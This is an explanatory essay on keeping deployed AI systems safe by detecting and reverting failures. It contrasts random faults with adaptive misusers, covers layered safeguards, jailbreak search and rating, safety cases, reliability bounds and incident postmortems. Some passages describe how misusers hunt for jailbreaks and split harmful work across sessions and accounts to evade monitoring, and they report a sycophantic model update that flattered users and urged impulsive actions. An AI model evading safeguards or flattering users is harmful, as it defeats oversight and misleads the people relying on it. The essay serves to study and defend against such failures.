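# Adaptive Misusers and Random Faults: When Detecting and Fixing Failures Keeps AI Systems Safe

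## What is detect-and-revert, and what does it assume?

Detect-and-revert is a strategy for keeping an AI system safe after its release. The developer monitors the system and ends each discovered failure by returning to an earlier version, changing the current one, or withdrawing the system. Operators of websites and apps have long worked this way. AI developers adopted the practice partly because nobody can list in advance everything that a model (the trained system at the core of an AI service) will do once millions of people use it.

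Detect-and-revert began as a way to handle accidents, such as a bad update or an unforeseen input. AI developers now also rely on it against people who want harmful help from a system and look for another way in when one is blocked. The tools are much the same in both uses, but the assumptions behind them may not carry over.

### The safeguards around one AI service

GPT-6 Astra, a model that the US company OpenAI began releasing on September 3, 2026, is a good example because OpenAI has described the model's protections layer by layer. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document released with the model, Astra can find unknown security flaws in well-protected software and build attacks on them without a person guiding each step. Measures meant to stop harmful use of such a model are called safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard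 evaluation* uses the term only for technical measures that prevent users from getting harmful information or actions from a model, but here it also covers measures against the users themselves, such as account bans.

Refusal training is Astra's first defence against harmful requests. OpenAI trained the model to decline requests for help with biological, chemical or cyber attacks, and gave it practice resisting attempts to trick it. To measure this layer alone, OpenAI tested the model on a fixed set of prompts that other AI models had been instructed to write to get past the refusals of GPT models. Astra refused 91.5% of the cyber prompts, which leaves roughly one in twelve for the rest of the system to catch. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), a paper on monitoring Google's Gemini models, also treats training as a first line of defence that does not yet prevent all misuse.

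Classifiers are smaller AI systems that check requests or answers and block those they classify as harmful. Astra's classifiers work in two stages. A fast one scans every conversation for messages that touch on biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. A slower one, which OpenAI calls a safety reasoner, then matches the answer to a category in a catalogue of threats and blocks it if the category is high-risk. Checks on text add delay and computation, as *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* points out, which is a reason to run the slower check only on a selection. For higher-risk uses, OpenAI adds classifiers that track the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while producing an answer. When their pattern suggests that harmful content may follow, the system holds back the text until another check clears it.

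Some misuse gets past all of this, and the later layers review it after the fact. Accounts that reach a set level of risk go to a deeper automated review and, in certain cases, to a human reviewer. Anthropic, a rival developer, explains in its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), which concerns weapons of mass destruction, that later review can be better because a classifier that runs after the conversation does not have to keep up with it and so can be more powerful. If the review confirms a problem, OpenAI can watch the account more closely, put it under stricter blocking, cut its access to the riskiest capabilities, or suspend or ban it. OpenAI describes enforcement against accounts as a coarse tool.

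Every layer can be made stricter, but that tends to produce more false positives, which are harmless requests that a safeguard blocks. In cybersecurity, harmless and harmful requests often look alike because defenders have to show that a software flaw is real. On a set of defensive tasks that involve writing a demonstration attack, Astra completed 2.4% under the standard safeguards and 92% under the access tier that OpenAI keeps for vetted defenders.

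OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a round-the-clock programme that investigates and closes new ways past the safeguards, along with regression tests that repeat old attacks to make sure they still fail. Together, these make the layered safeguards a case of detect-and-revert.

### Random faults and adaptive misusers

A random fault is a failure that ordinary use or a faulty update triggers without anyone intending it. Suppose a travel company updates its AI booking assistant, and the new version reads "4/5" as 5 April where the old one read 4 May. Customers arrive at the airport on the wrong day, many complain, and an engineer restores last month's version the same afternoon. This is a rollback, a return to an earlier version known to behave acceptably. Because nobody caused the fault on purpose, nobody will try to bring it back in another form.

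An adaptive misuser is a person or group who tries to use a system for harm and switches methods when the developer blocks one. Suppose a fraudster asks the same assistant to write emails from a fake airline, and it refuses. After an evening of attempts, he finds a wording that works and sends several hundred emails before the company notices. A rollback would not help, because last month's version would have written the emails too. The engineers instead use a patch, which is a change that blocks a known failure while the system stays in service. The next morning, the fraudster opens a new account and starts looking for another wording that works.

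The fraudster's wording is a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. How much a jailbreak matters depends on what the safeguards were meant to prevent, as Kumari notes in the newspaper article *Explained*, citing Microsoft's threat-intelligence team. It also depends on the range of requests the jailbreak unlocks. The fraudster's wording unlocked one kind of email, while a universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of harmful requests, so its user doesn't have to defeat the safeguards again for each question.

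Definitions of "universal" differ in strictness. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, require a mechanical procedure that turns any question into one that gets the same answer as a model without restrictions would give. Anthropic's definition is looser and perhaps more practical. Its "highly effective universal jailbreak" extracts detailed and accurate answers to the majority of questions in a domain. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI and Anthropic, has drafted a scale for rating a jailbreak's reach. As Tom's Hardware reports in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, the scale runs from zero, for a jailbreak that serves a single action or target, to three, for one that works unaltered across at least two unrelated kinds of cyber operation. OpenAI thinks it likely that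 some universal jailbreaks exist for any model built on deep learning, the technique behind all current systems of this type, and says it aims to make them slow and laborious to find.

### The argument in five premises

The detect-and-revert argument concludes that a system can be acceptably safe even though its developer released it with weaknesses that nobody had yet found. Five premises carry that conclusion:

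1. Failures show up in monitoring.
2. The harm done before the fix is tolerable.
3. There is a safe state to return to.
4. The fix holds.
5. Fixing one failure does not bring the next one sooner.

A simple formula shows how these assumptions fit together. The exposure window is the time from the first use of a weakness until the developer closes it. If *N* weaknesses come into use in a year, each stays open for *W* days on average, and harm accrues at a rate of *h* per day while one is open, the year's harm is *N* × *W* × *h*. Good monitoring and a safe state within reach keep *W* short. The harm from any one failure, *W* × *h*, has to be tolerable. Fixes that hold and do not hasten the next failure keep *N* from growing.

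Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) make this argument for jailbreaks in *Rapid Response*. They proposed that developers watch for new jailbreaks and block them quickly, because attackers had broken several defences designed to withstand all attacks, some within hours of publication. Their conditions for success cover much of the list above. The developer has to find jailbreaks before malicious users exploit them, update the system fast, and use a method of repair that also stops variants, and each single failure has to be low-stakes. They do not require a safe state to return to, since their repairs update the system instead of restoring an earlier version. On the last premise, they only caution that attackers who learn how the response works may design attacks around it, and they leave the matter to further research.

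An adaptive misuser weakens all five premises, for different reasons. Monitoring, for example, becomes harder. The travel company learned about its date fault from customers who hadn't got what they wanted, but a misuser who gets what he asked for has nothing to complain about and good reason to look ordinary. OpenAI's description of how attackers might use Astra includes people who combine individually permissible steps across sessions, accounts and products into a harmful whole, so a reviewer might see nothing wrong in any single conversation.

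A random fault does harm wherever it happens to occur, but a misuser can also choose the most useful thing the weakness gives him and act quickly before it is fixed. He keeps what he has learned after the patch. The harm he can do therefore depends heavily on how long he needs help. Anthropic assumed that a person without expertise who wanted to build a weapon of mass destruction would need dozens of answers over weeks or months, and it could often adjust its classifiers within one to ten days of finding a problem. On that basis, it expected highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks to be available for one day in every five to ten, or less, which is at most about 37 to 73 days a year. Those days would matter less if a project lasting months needed help throughout. Anthropic acknowledged that its protection is weaker against threats for which a small amount of guidance is enough.

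Rollback depends on an older version that was safe, and a good record in ordinary use is weak evidence of safety against attack, because the older version may have had that record only because nobody had yet found a way to exploit it. On OpenAI's hostile prompts about high-risk biology, Astra refused 97.3%, while its predecessors GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 Thinking refused 5.8% and 11.5%. The comparison is unfair to the older models, because OpenAI built the prompts to defeat them and tested all three without classifiers, so the figures do not measure how these services perform with real users. But a developer that responded to a problem in the newest model by restoring an earlier one would bring back a model with this weakness. The developer can still take the service offline, as Anthropic did with Claude Fable 5 in 2026, but then every legitimate user loses access.

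A patch for the date fault only has to fix that fault, but a patch for a jailbreak has to deal with whatever the misuser tries next, which may be a slight variation on the old method or something unrelated. Anthropic expects that some future attacks will get round its quick repairs entirely and require a different kind of defence.

Detect-and-revert assumes that one repair does not hasten the next failure. This mostly holds for random faults, since correcting date errors gives nobody a motive to look for errors in currency conversion. But closing a jailbreak gives the person who used it a motive to look for another, and how it was closed may teach them what the developer can see. However, Anthropic expects repairs to make the whole system more robust over time, since defences trained against one category of jailbreak have also stopped categories absent from the training. It also expects attackers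 to develop new techniques against classifiers, and it left open which effect will be larger.

### Safety cases and two sources of confidence

A developer who wants to defend a release on these grounds needs to lay out the argument so that others can challenge it. The usual form is a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, and makers of cars and hospital equipment later adopted them (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*). A safety case divides one broad claim into smaller ones until each is narrow enough to test against evidence. For a service like Astra, the broad claim might be that its release does not raise the expected harm from cyberattacks above a stated level. Smaller claims would then concern how many hours it takes to get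 past the classifiers, or how much time a misuser loses to a ban.

Some of the evidence comes from before the release. A red team, people engaged to attack a system so that its defenders find the weaknesses first, tries to get harmful answers out of it, and the developer records how much effort that took. Part of this work can be automated. One portion of OpenAI's automated search for jailbreaks in Astra used an estimated 200,000 hours of computing on graphics chips, and the searches found new jailbreaks, which OpenAI mitigated before launch. Four outside firms found none that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. Such results are evidence about the system as it stood when testing stopped. They don't cover methods that nobody had thought of, and more people try to get harmful answers after release.

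Confidence gained by correcting failures afterwards depends on the developer's ability to notice them and end them in time. The evidence is about how the organisation will act in future, and includes how many planted attacks its monitoring caught, how long past repairs took, and how often repaired weaknesses reopened. Anthropic's 2025 policy required red-teaming to show that realistic attackers were highly unlikely to be able to consistently extract dangerous help. The company also had to show that it would find and repair any breach promptly enough to prevent a meaningful increase in an attacker's ability to cause catastrophe. The more a developer trusts its repairs, the less it has to prove before launch, and the more its confidence depends on the five premises.

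Specialists in older safety-critical industries object to how AI developers have drawn this line. Feakins and colleagues argue that safety cases for AI mostly rest on the developer having found no problem when it tested the finished system, with monitoring added afterwards. They compare this with aircraft engines, which are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout development, with testing as only one step. They want the safety case to cover everything from the first design choices to the system's retirement. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) partly does this for the period after release by linking each claim to live measurements, so that reviewers can check and update the argument as the system changes.

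Clymer and colleagues join the two sources of confidence through three rules. The developer does not release a system whose estimated risk exceeds the threshold, keeps the red team working after release, and acts before the estimate crosses the threshold. The last rule is the most demanding because a developer that needs a month to react, the placeholder figure in their example, has to forecast how far the risk could climb in that month. For ordinary faults, engineers can draw on the theory of reliability growth, which describes how a system fails less often as they find and remove its defects.

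## Why does detect-and-revert work against random faults?

Ordinary use uncovers a system's random faults, starting with the frequent ones. On a busy service, a fault that spoils one conversation in a thousand turns up within minutes. A one-in-a-billion fault may stay hidden for months, but it does little damage in that time. So a developer who fixes each fault when it appears removes the most harmful ones early.

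Random faults also tend to appear at a known time. According to Google's *Canarying Releases*, a guide for engineers who run online services, new software or new settings trigger most of the company's incidents. The engineers know what they changed and when, and they usually still have the previous working version.

### Releasing in stages

In a staged release, which Google calls "canarying", the operator sends a small share of traffic to the new version for a limited time, compares it with the old version, and expands the release only if nothing goes wrong. If the new version fails on 20% of requests but receives only 5% of the traffic, 1% of all requests fail. Noticing the fault and rolling back takes about as long as it would after a full release, so the damage shrinks in proportion to the share of traffic exposed.

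How much traffic the first stage needs depends on *p*, the chance that a single conversation sets off the fault. If conversations are independent, all *n* of them go well with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so at least one reveals the fault with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

Suppose a service handles 10 million conversations a day, and an update introduces a fault that spoils one conversation in 10,000. A test of 1,000 conversations before release has only a 9.5% chance of triggering it. If the developer then gives the update 1% of a day's traffic, or 100,000 conversations, the chance rises to 99.995%, and about ten users get a bad answer. A release to everyone would have spoiled about 1,000 conversations that day. A fault a hundred times rarer would probably go unnoticed in the 1% stage, but even at full release it would spoil only about ten conversations a day.

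Users or monitors also have to notice the failure. If they notice only one failure in a hundred, the formula still holds with *p* a hundred times smaller, and the chance of catching the example fault in the first stage drops back to 9.5%. Google advises operators to watch a few measurements, perhaps a dozen at most, that reflect problems users would feel, and to run the first stage long enough, and at busy enough times, for its traffic to resemble overall traffic.

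Testing before release is especially weak for language models. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, point out that test sets contain hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. They also give each query its own probability of producing the unwanted behaviour, rather than assuming the same risk for all. The chance of at least one failure is then one minus the product of each query's chance of not producing that behaviour.

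Their method estimates the risk of rare failures that a small test misses. The researchers measured each test query's chance of causing a failure, even when that chance was tiny, then fitted a line to the ten riskiest queries and extended it to larger numbers of queries. When they forecast the risk from 90,000 queries using 900, 86% of their forecasts about dangerous chemical and biological information came within a factor of ten of the true risk. A developer could use such forecasts to decide how large the first stage should be. But the method assumes that the test queries come from the same mix as the real ones, and the researchers found it sensitive to which queries were in the test.

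Finding examples of rare behaviour in the laboratory also takes a lot of work. *PosteriorBench* (2026) compares methods for building generators of realistic examples on demand. No earlier training method beat a plain baseline, which samples answers from the model, keeps those that show the behaviour, and trains a copy of the model on them. Some faults will probably still appear first in real use.

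Koopman and Wagner (2020), in *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, had already accepted this for cars. Traditional safety engineering requires the first unit sold to be safe enough for mass production, with no later changes except occasional recalls. Koopman and Wagner doubted that anyone could demonstrate such safety in advance for a system built with machine learning. They proposed that developers show the expected level of safety is acceptable, admit that the true level might be worse, and use feedback after release to reduce the uncertainty quickly. This is a good argument for releasing an imperfect system only if the feedback is fast and the early failures are tolerable.

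### A bound on the failures that remain

Some faults will pass every stage. Bishop and Bloomfield, in *A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction* (1996), found an upper limit on how often the remaining faults can cause failures. Calculating this limit requires an estimate of how many faults the system started with, but not of how often each one causes failures.

If a fault causes failures at an average rate of λ per conversation, the chance that it has caused none after *T* conversations is e^(−λ*T*). The developer fixes a fault after its first failure, so only a fault that has not yet caused one still adds λ to the failure rate. The fault's expected contribution to the failure rate after *T* conversations is therefore λe^(−λ*T*).

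This quantity is small when λ is large, because a frequent fault has almost certainly appeared already, and when λ is small, because the fault rarely occurs. Its derivative with respect to λ is e^(−λ*T*)(1 − λ*T*), which is zero when λ = 1/*T*. The contribution of a single fault is largest there, at 1/(e*T*), where e is about 2.718, so *N* faults together contribute at most *N*/(e*T*).

After 10 million conversations, a service that started with 100 faults has a remaining failure rate of at most 100/(2.718 × 10 million), or about 3.7 failures per million conversations. At that rate, it would produce at most about 37 failures in the next 10 million. The table shows how much a single fault contributes at different frequencies.

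| How often the fault strikes | Chance that it is still hidden after 10 million conversations | Expected failures from it in the next 10 million, at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million | 0.005% | 0.0005 |
| 1 in 10 million | 37% | 0.37 |
| 1 in 100 million | 90% | 0.09 |
| 1 in 1 billion | 99% | 0.01 |

The figure of 37 is pessimistic for two reasons. First, it assumes a constant failure rate over the second 10 million conversations, although the developer keeps fixing faults. If the developer fixes each fault after its first failure, a fault can cause at most one failure in the second stretch. The chance that it stays hidden through the first stretch and appears in the second is never above one in four, so the expected number of failures is at most 25. Second, the bound assumes that all 100 faults have the worst frequency. Bishop and Bloomfield calculated that if the faults were spread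 across five orders of magnitude, the true failure rate could be about a quarter of the bound.

The bound also halves each time the amount of use doubles, even if nobody has found a new fault in the meantime, because a long run without failures is evidence that the remaining faults are rare.

The bound depends on people using the system in a steady way, the developer noticing and fixing each fault at its first failure, and no fix making anything else worse. Bishop and Bloomfield examined what happens when each of these conditions does not hold. If usage changes, the failure rate can jump because the new kind of use reaches untested parts of the system. It then falls again as the developer finds and fixes the faults there. If a fault has to cause *d* failures before engineers identify it, the bound becomes *Nd*/(e*T*). With 50 failures for each fix, the 37 in the example becomes about 1,840.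 If a repair introduces a new fault, the operating time for that fault is counted from the repair, but after enough further use its contribution to the failure rate is limited in much the same way as that of the fault it replaced.

Bishop and Bloomfield compared the bound with records of real software. In one experiment, they tested programs known to contain 31 faults with a constant mix of inputs, and most of the gaps between failures were longer than the bound required. The one point that fell far below it came from a faulty correction, which had little effect on later improvement. Data from telephone exchanges in service were more uneven. Reliability was sometimes more than ten times better than the bound, but it dropped after heavy use, apparently because engineers were installing exchanges at new sites with different patterns of calls. Bishop and Bloomfield acknowledge that much of their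 evidence comes from mass-produced industrial systems, where the bound's conditions are most likely to hold.

*N* is the hardest number to estimate for an AI model. Engineers can estimate how many mistakes remain in a program from its length, but nobody has a comparable method for a trained model, whose bad behaviours may not divide into separate faults that someone can count and remove. Bishop and Bloomfield considered the extreme case of infinitely many, infinitely small faults, in which testing and correction leave the failure rate unchanged. Models probably lie somewhere between that case and ordinary software. The bound is more useful for the software around the model, and for explaining why correction works at all, than for making forecasts about a particular chatbot. It also doesn't apply when people steer their use towards the remaining faults, because it assumes steady usage.

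### Faulty updates at OpenAI and Anthropic

On Thursday, April 24, 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. According to the company's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI completed the rollout on Friday and watched the results over the weekend. By Sunday, the problem was clear. That night, engineers changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with each conversation, and on Monday they began a full rollback, which took around 24 hours. The exposure window was about five days, on a service that 500 million people used each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

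OpenAI had run a trial with a small group of users before the launch. The trial measured whether people liked the new version, and they did, as people often like flattery. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and launched because the user data were good. It later called this the wrong decision. A larger trial would have helped little, because it would still not have measured sycophancy.

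The cause was also hard to see in advance. OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Its early assessment was that, together, they weakened the signal that had limited sycophancy. The company also said that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than a year earlier. This change in usage, of a kind the bound does not allow for, made the fault more harmful than it would have been before.

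Anthropic's faults lay in the machinery that runs its Claude models, not in the models' training. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three overlapping bugs:

- From August 5, the company sent some requests to servers that it had configured for much longer conversations. At first, this affected 0.8% of requests to the Sonnet 4 model. A routine change on August 29 increased the number, and in the worst hour, on August 31, it reached 16%.
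- On August 25, a misconfiguration began to corrupt some answers, for example by inserting Thai or Chinese characters into replies to English questions.
- At about the same time, a rewrite of the code that picks each next word exposed a bug in a compiler, the software that translates code for the chips. The model sometimes lost the most likely word from its options.

Users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic could not at first distinguish their reports from the usual variation in feedback and opened an investigation only late in the month. Its tests had missed the bugs, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, and so had trials of new versions on small groups. Each bug produced different symptoms on different platforms, and the company's privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. Once engineers had identified a cause, they could usually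 act within days.

Three more faults affected Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, in spring 2026. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026), one change reduced how much the model reasoned by default, another accidentally and repeatedly deleted its earlier reasoning, and a third told it to keep its answers short. As in 2025, the company found early complaints hard to distinguish from normal variation, and neither its tests nor its staff's use reproduced the problems at first. The table compares all seven cases.

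| Fault | Time in service | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic GPT-4o, 2025 | About 5 days | New system prompt, then rollback |
| Misrouted Claude requests, 2025 | 30 days until the first fix, 44 until it reached every platform | Corrected routing |
| Corrupted Claude answers, 2025 | 8 days | Rollback |
| Compiler bug, 2025 | About 10 days on one model, 18 on another | Rollback, then a different method |
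| Reduced reasoning in Claude Code, 2026 | 34 days | Return to the old setting |
| Deleted reasoning in Claude Code, 2026 | 15 days | Patch |
| Short-answer instruction in Claude Code, 2026 | 4 days | Removal of the instruction |

These accounts come from the companies themselves and cover faults that users noticed. They are still good evidence for one part of the argument, because developers ended every fault described, most of them by going back to what had worked before.

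An operator with a known good earlier version can roll back to it without diagnosing the fault. Without one, according to Google, the operator has to find the defect, fix it and install a new version while users are still affected. Anthropic could not reproduce the compiler bug on Sonnet 4, but it reverted the change there anyway as a precaution. It could do so because the earlier code had served the same users tolerably well, and they had no reason to behave differently when it was restored.

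The cases are weaker evidence that fixes hold. In December 2024, Anthropic found that its system occasionally dropped the most probable word, and it installed a workaround. In August 2025, its engineers removed the workaround because they believed they had solved the underlying problem. The workaround had been hiding a deeper compiler bug, which then reached users. The repair let this fault through even though nobody was looking for a weakness, but Anthropic could at least roll the repair back.

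In several of these cases, most of the time went to detecting the fault. Taking a month to detect worse programming answers is a nuisance and a commercial cost. The sycophantic update ran for only five days, but OpenAI itself linked such behaviour to mental health, emotional over-reliance and risky conduct. Its account gives no estimate of how many people acted on bad advice in that time, and a rollback cannot undo what they did.

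### What testing cannot establish

Some failures are so serious that a developer cannot wait for one to happen before fixing the cause. The developer would need to know before release that the rate of such failures is extremely low. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) argued in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that testing cannot establish this for complex software. One of their examples was the requirement that civil airliners have fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion flight hours.

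Their central calculation assumes the best result a test can produce, which is no failures. If a system has run for a time *t*₀ without failing, and the observer knew nothing about its reliability beforehand, the probability that it runs for a further time *t* without failing is *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*). After 1,000 failure-free hours, the chance of another 1,000 is one half. For an even chance of a billion failure-free hours, the observer would first need to see the system run that long without failing, which is about 114,000 years.

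The same formula applies to conversations. A chatbot that has completed 10 million conversations without a disastrous answer has a 50% chance of completing the next 10 million without one, and about a 1% chance of completing the next billion. A service with 10 million conversations a day reaches a billion in 100 days.

Littlewood and Strigini accept that an observer who already has good reason to trust the system can claim more, but they found that such a claim rests almost entirely on the prior trust. Someone who can test for only 1,000 hours and wants to claim an even chance of a million hours without failure must more or less believe that claim before testing. Good development methods justify some trust, but Littlewood and Strigini found little hard evidence of how much.

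Finding and fixing faults does not solve the problem either, because the returns diminish. In one set of test data that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, the average time to the next failure grew from 289 units after the 40th failure to 1,054 after the 130th, while the total running time grew from 6,380 to 74,364. Nearly twelve times as much testing had made the system less than four times as reliable. The faults that caused frequent failures had been fixed. The remaining ones took longer to find, and fixing them improved reliability less. Littlewood and Strigini also cite a study of some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

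A bad fix can introduce a fault of any size, so a good record from before the fix becomes weaker evidence of reliability, and only a long period of trouble-free use afterwards restores confidence. Littlewood and Strigini report that the reliability of some very large programs eventually stops improving because the next fix is as likely to do harm as good. An AI developer who updates a model every few weeks has to rebuild part of this confidence after each update.

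Faster computers have changed the limits since then. *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) noted that engineers could now simulate far more testing than before, and it objected to readers who thought the two researchers had set one numerical limit for all software. The limit depends on the system and on the evidence available about it. But the paper added that when testing becomes easier, other doubts matter more, such as whether the test set-up and the program that judges the results are trustworthy. A chatbot developer can simulate millions of conversations, but the simulated users may not behave like real ones and the automatic judge may miss a bad answer, so a bad update can pass its tests, as the GPT-4o update did.

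Aircraft makers get round this problem by justifying confidence in only a limited period of operation at a time. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) gives the example of the Airbus A320 family, whose aircraft had by then made over 62 million flights, while test flights before certification might number only about a thousand. Those test flights could help to justify confidence in a few aircraft for their first six months, but not in the type for its whole working life. If the six months pass without a failure, they provide evidence for operating a larger fleet for the next six. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes how researchers have since formalised this approach for self-driving cars, linking each stage of release to a cautious estimate of the chance that the cars will run without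 failure for a limited period ahead.

An AI developer can argue in the same way for a gradual release, accepting a limited risk from a small number of users and expanding as the safety record grows. Someone must still judge how much risk is acceptable at the start. Littlewood and Strigini thought society should make that judgement openly instead of stretching the technical evidence to cover it. The argument also requires each period of use to resemble the one before, which stops being true once people start looking for weaknesses.

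## What changes when someone is searching for the next weakness?

Ordinary users encounter a weakness only when their normal requests happen to trigger it. Someone searching for one can try whatever seems most likely to break the system and use each refusal to choose the next attempt. Security engineers have dealt with such opponents for decades, and some have tried to adapt the mathematics of reliability to the problem.

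Anderson and Needham, in *Programming Satan's Computer* (1995), studied cryptographic protocols, the short exchanges of messages by which computers prove to each other who they are. Although an exchange has only about two to five messages, a disastrous flaw in one published protocol went unnoticed for twelve years, and one in another protocol, which Needham had helped to design, for seventeen. Anderson and Needham explained this by the presence of an opponent who can alter messages at will. The designer is in effect programming a computer that gives subtly wrong answers at the worst possible moment, which they called Satan's computer. Its counterpart is Murphy's computer, on which programs have to work despite random errors and mistakes, as Schneier (2001) puts it in *Foreword to Security Engineering by Ross Anderson*.

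An opponent doesn't have to be brilliant to find a weakness. Anderson and Needham cite surveys of banks and electricity meters in which most security failures came from people exploiting simple blunders in design or management. At one large British bank, a criminal discovered that he could withdraw money from other people's accounts with his own card and PIN, and he taught the trick to others. Customers would not have stumbled on it by accident, even over years of normal use. The bank eventually had to stop letting its cash machines work offline.

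### Measuring effort instead of time

Reliability engineers usually measure how long a system runs before it fails. Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues (1993), in *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security*, looked for a similar measure of security and concluded that time is rarely suitable, because a system that nobody attacks can run indefinitely without a breach. They proposed measuring the attacker's effort instead, which includes time, money, skill, and whatever the attacker learned by practising on a different system.

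If *E* is the effort needed for the next breach, the security function is *R*(*e*) = P(*E* > *e*), the probability that the system withstands an attacker who spends effort *e*. If half of all attackers who spend 40 hours on a chatbot get through, *R*(40 hours) is 0.5. The hazard rate is the chance, per unit of further effort, that the attacker succeeds, given that all earlier effort failed. For random faults, this rate stays roughly constant while the system and its use stay the same, so the next conversation is about as likely to go wrong as the last one.

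When an attacker is searching for a weakness, the chance that the next attempt succeeds can rise with each failed one. Littlewood and colleagues describe an attacker who guesses passwords and never repeats a guess. With 10,000 possible passwords, the first guess has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success. After 9,000 wrong guesses, the next has a 1 in 1,000 chance, and the attacker could sell the list of wrong guesses to somebody else. The system's owner sees 9,000 repelled attacks. In reliability engineering, a long run without failure is a reason for confidence, but here it means the attacker has ruled out nine-tenths of the possible passwords.

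The hazard rate can also fall, since an attacker may run out of ideas. But he may also invent an attack that neither he nor the owner had imagined at the start. Littlewood and colleagues concluded that security never has the fixed mix of inputs assumed by reliability models and by the limit on undiscovered faults, *N*/(e*T*). They were less sure how much this matters in practice, because an ingenious attack and a freak accident both present the owner with an input he hadn't thought of. They wanted experiments to settle such questions, and Olovsson, Jonsson and colleagues (1995) followed with two on how to measure an attacker's effort and reward, in *Towards operational measures of computer security*.

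Littlewood and colleagues also distinguished how much effort a breach takes from how much effort people spend, which a count of breaches per year combines. Suppose a jailbreak takes 40 hours of work on average. If misusers together spend 400 hours a year looking, they will find about ten. If the service becomes more useful to them and they spend 4,000 hours, they will find about a hundred, even with the same safeguards. The *N* in the formula *N* × *W* × *h* therefore depends on how much misusers want what the system offers as well as on how well the developer built it.

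### Random sampling and directed search

Suppose an AI service has 100 weaknesses, and ordinary use triggers each of them once in a billion conversations on average. Each has a 99% chance of staying hidden through the first 10 million conversations, so about 99 remain. Together they would cause about one failure in the next 10 million conversations, which is an excellent record for random faults and far below the *N*/(e*T*) bound of about 37.

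Now suppose that each of a misuser's attempts is 10,000 times more likely than an ordinary conversation to hit any given weakness. Each attempt then has about a 99 × 10,000 ÷ 1 billion chance of success, or roughly one in a thousand. The misuser can expect to succeed after about 1,000 attempts and has a 95% chance of succeeding within 3,000. The table shows how much the developer gains from different ways of removing weaknesses.

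| What the developer has done | Weaknesses left | Failures in the next 10 million ordinary conversations | Attempts a misuser needs on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed what 10 million ordinary conversations revealed | 99 | 1 | 1,010 |
| Also fixed the first weakness the misuser found | 98 | 1 | 1,020 |
| Fixed what 700 million ordinary conversations revealed | 50 | 0.5 | 2,000 |
| Fixed what 10 million ordinary conversations and 100,000 red-team attempts revealed | 36 | 0.4 | 2,700 |
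| Fixed what 10 million ordinary conversations and 300,000 red-team attempts revealed | 5 | 0.05 | 20,000 |

Fixing the weakness that a misuser has just used makes his next search only about 1% longer. Fixing the weaknesses that show up in ordinary use helps little more. A service with 10 million conversations a day would need 70 days to halve the number of weaknesses, and that would only double the misuser's work.

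A red team does much better, but only because the example assumes that its members search exactly as the misuser does, so that each of their attempts is worth 10,000 ordinary conversations. If they search differently, they may remove many weaknesses he would never have tried and miss the ones he would. The factor of 10,000 is also invented, and in reality it would differ from one weakness to the next and probably grow as the misuser learned.

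### One attacker against ten million hours of testing

Anderson's *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001) describes a hypothetical in which the defender has far more resources than the attacker. A product the size of Windows 2000 has a million bugs, each of which appears on average once in a billion hours of testing. Paddy works for the Irish Republican Army and wants to break into a British Army computer to get a list of informers. He has a day job and can test for only 1,000 hours a year. Brian, who has to stop him, has the source code, dozens of experts and information from allied governments, together giving him 10 million hours of testing a year.

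With a million bugs, testing reveals one about every 1,000 hours, so Paddy finds a bug in his first year. Brian puts in 10,000 times as much effort and finds thousands, but that stops Paddy only if Paddy's bug is among them. Anderson put Brian's total at 100,000 bugs and the chance that it included Paddy's at 10%. The rates in the story actually give 10,000 bugs and a chance of 1%. At those rates, Brian would have found just under a tenth of the bugs after ten years, and he would need about 69 years to find half of them.

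Anderson considered several things that might help Brian. Even if only 1% of the bugs affect security, Paddy could make up the difference with a hundred helpers, or a market where attackers trade bugs, and his side would still work far less than Brian's. A single repair might remove many bugs at once, such as a new compiler that prevents a kind of programming error responsible for half of them. Or engineers could make the security-critical part of the system small enough that they can find every bug in it.

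AI developers' best hope is repairs that cover a whole class of weaknesses. Confining the critical function to a small part of the system is harder, because nobody can point to the part of a trained model that decides whether it will help with a harmful request. A classifier placed in front of the model is smaller, but it is also a trained system.

### When attack and defence gain equally

In *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* (2002), Anderson asked whether publishing a program's source code helps its attackers or its defenders more. He started from work on reliability growth by Bishop and Bloomfield, who had shown that the rate of failures from undiscovered faults is at worst inversely proportional to the amount of testing. Anderson, Brady and Ball had shown that large systems should follow this pattern, not just stay within it as a limit. After *t* tests, the failure rate is about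 *K*/*t*, where *K* depends on how good the code was at the start.

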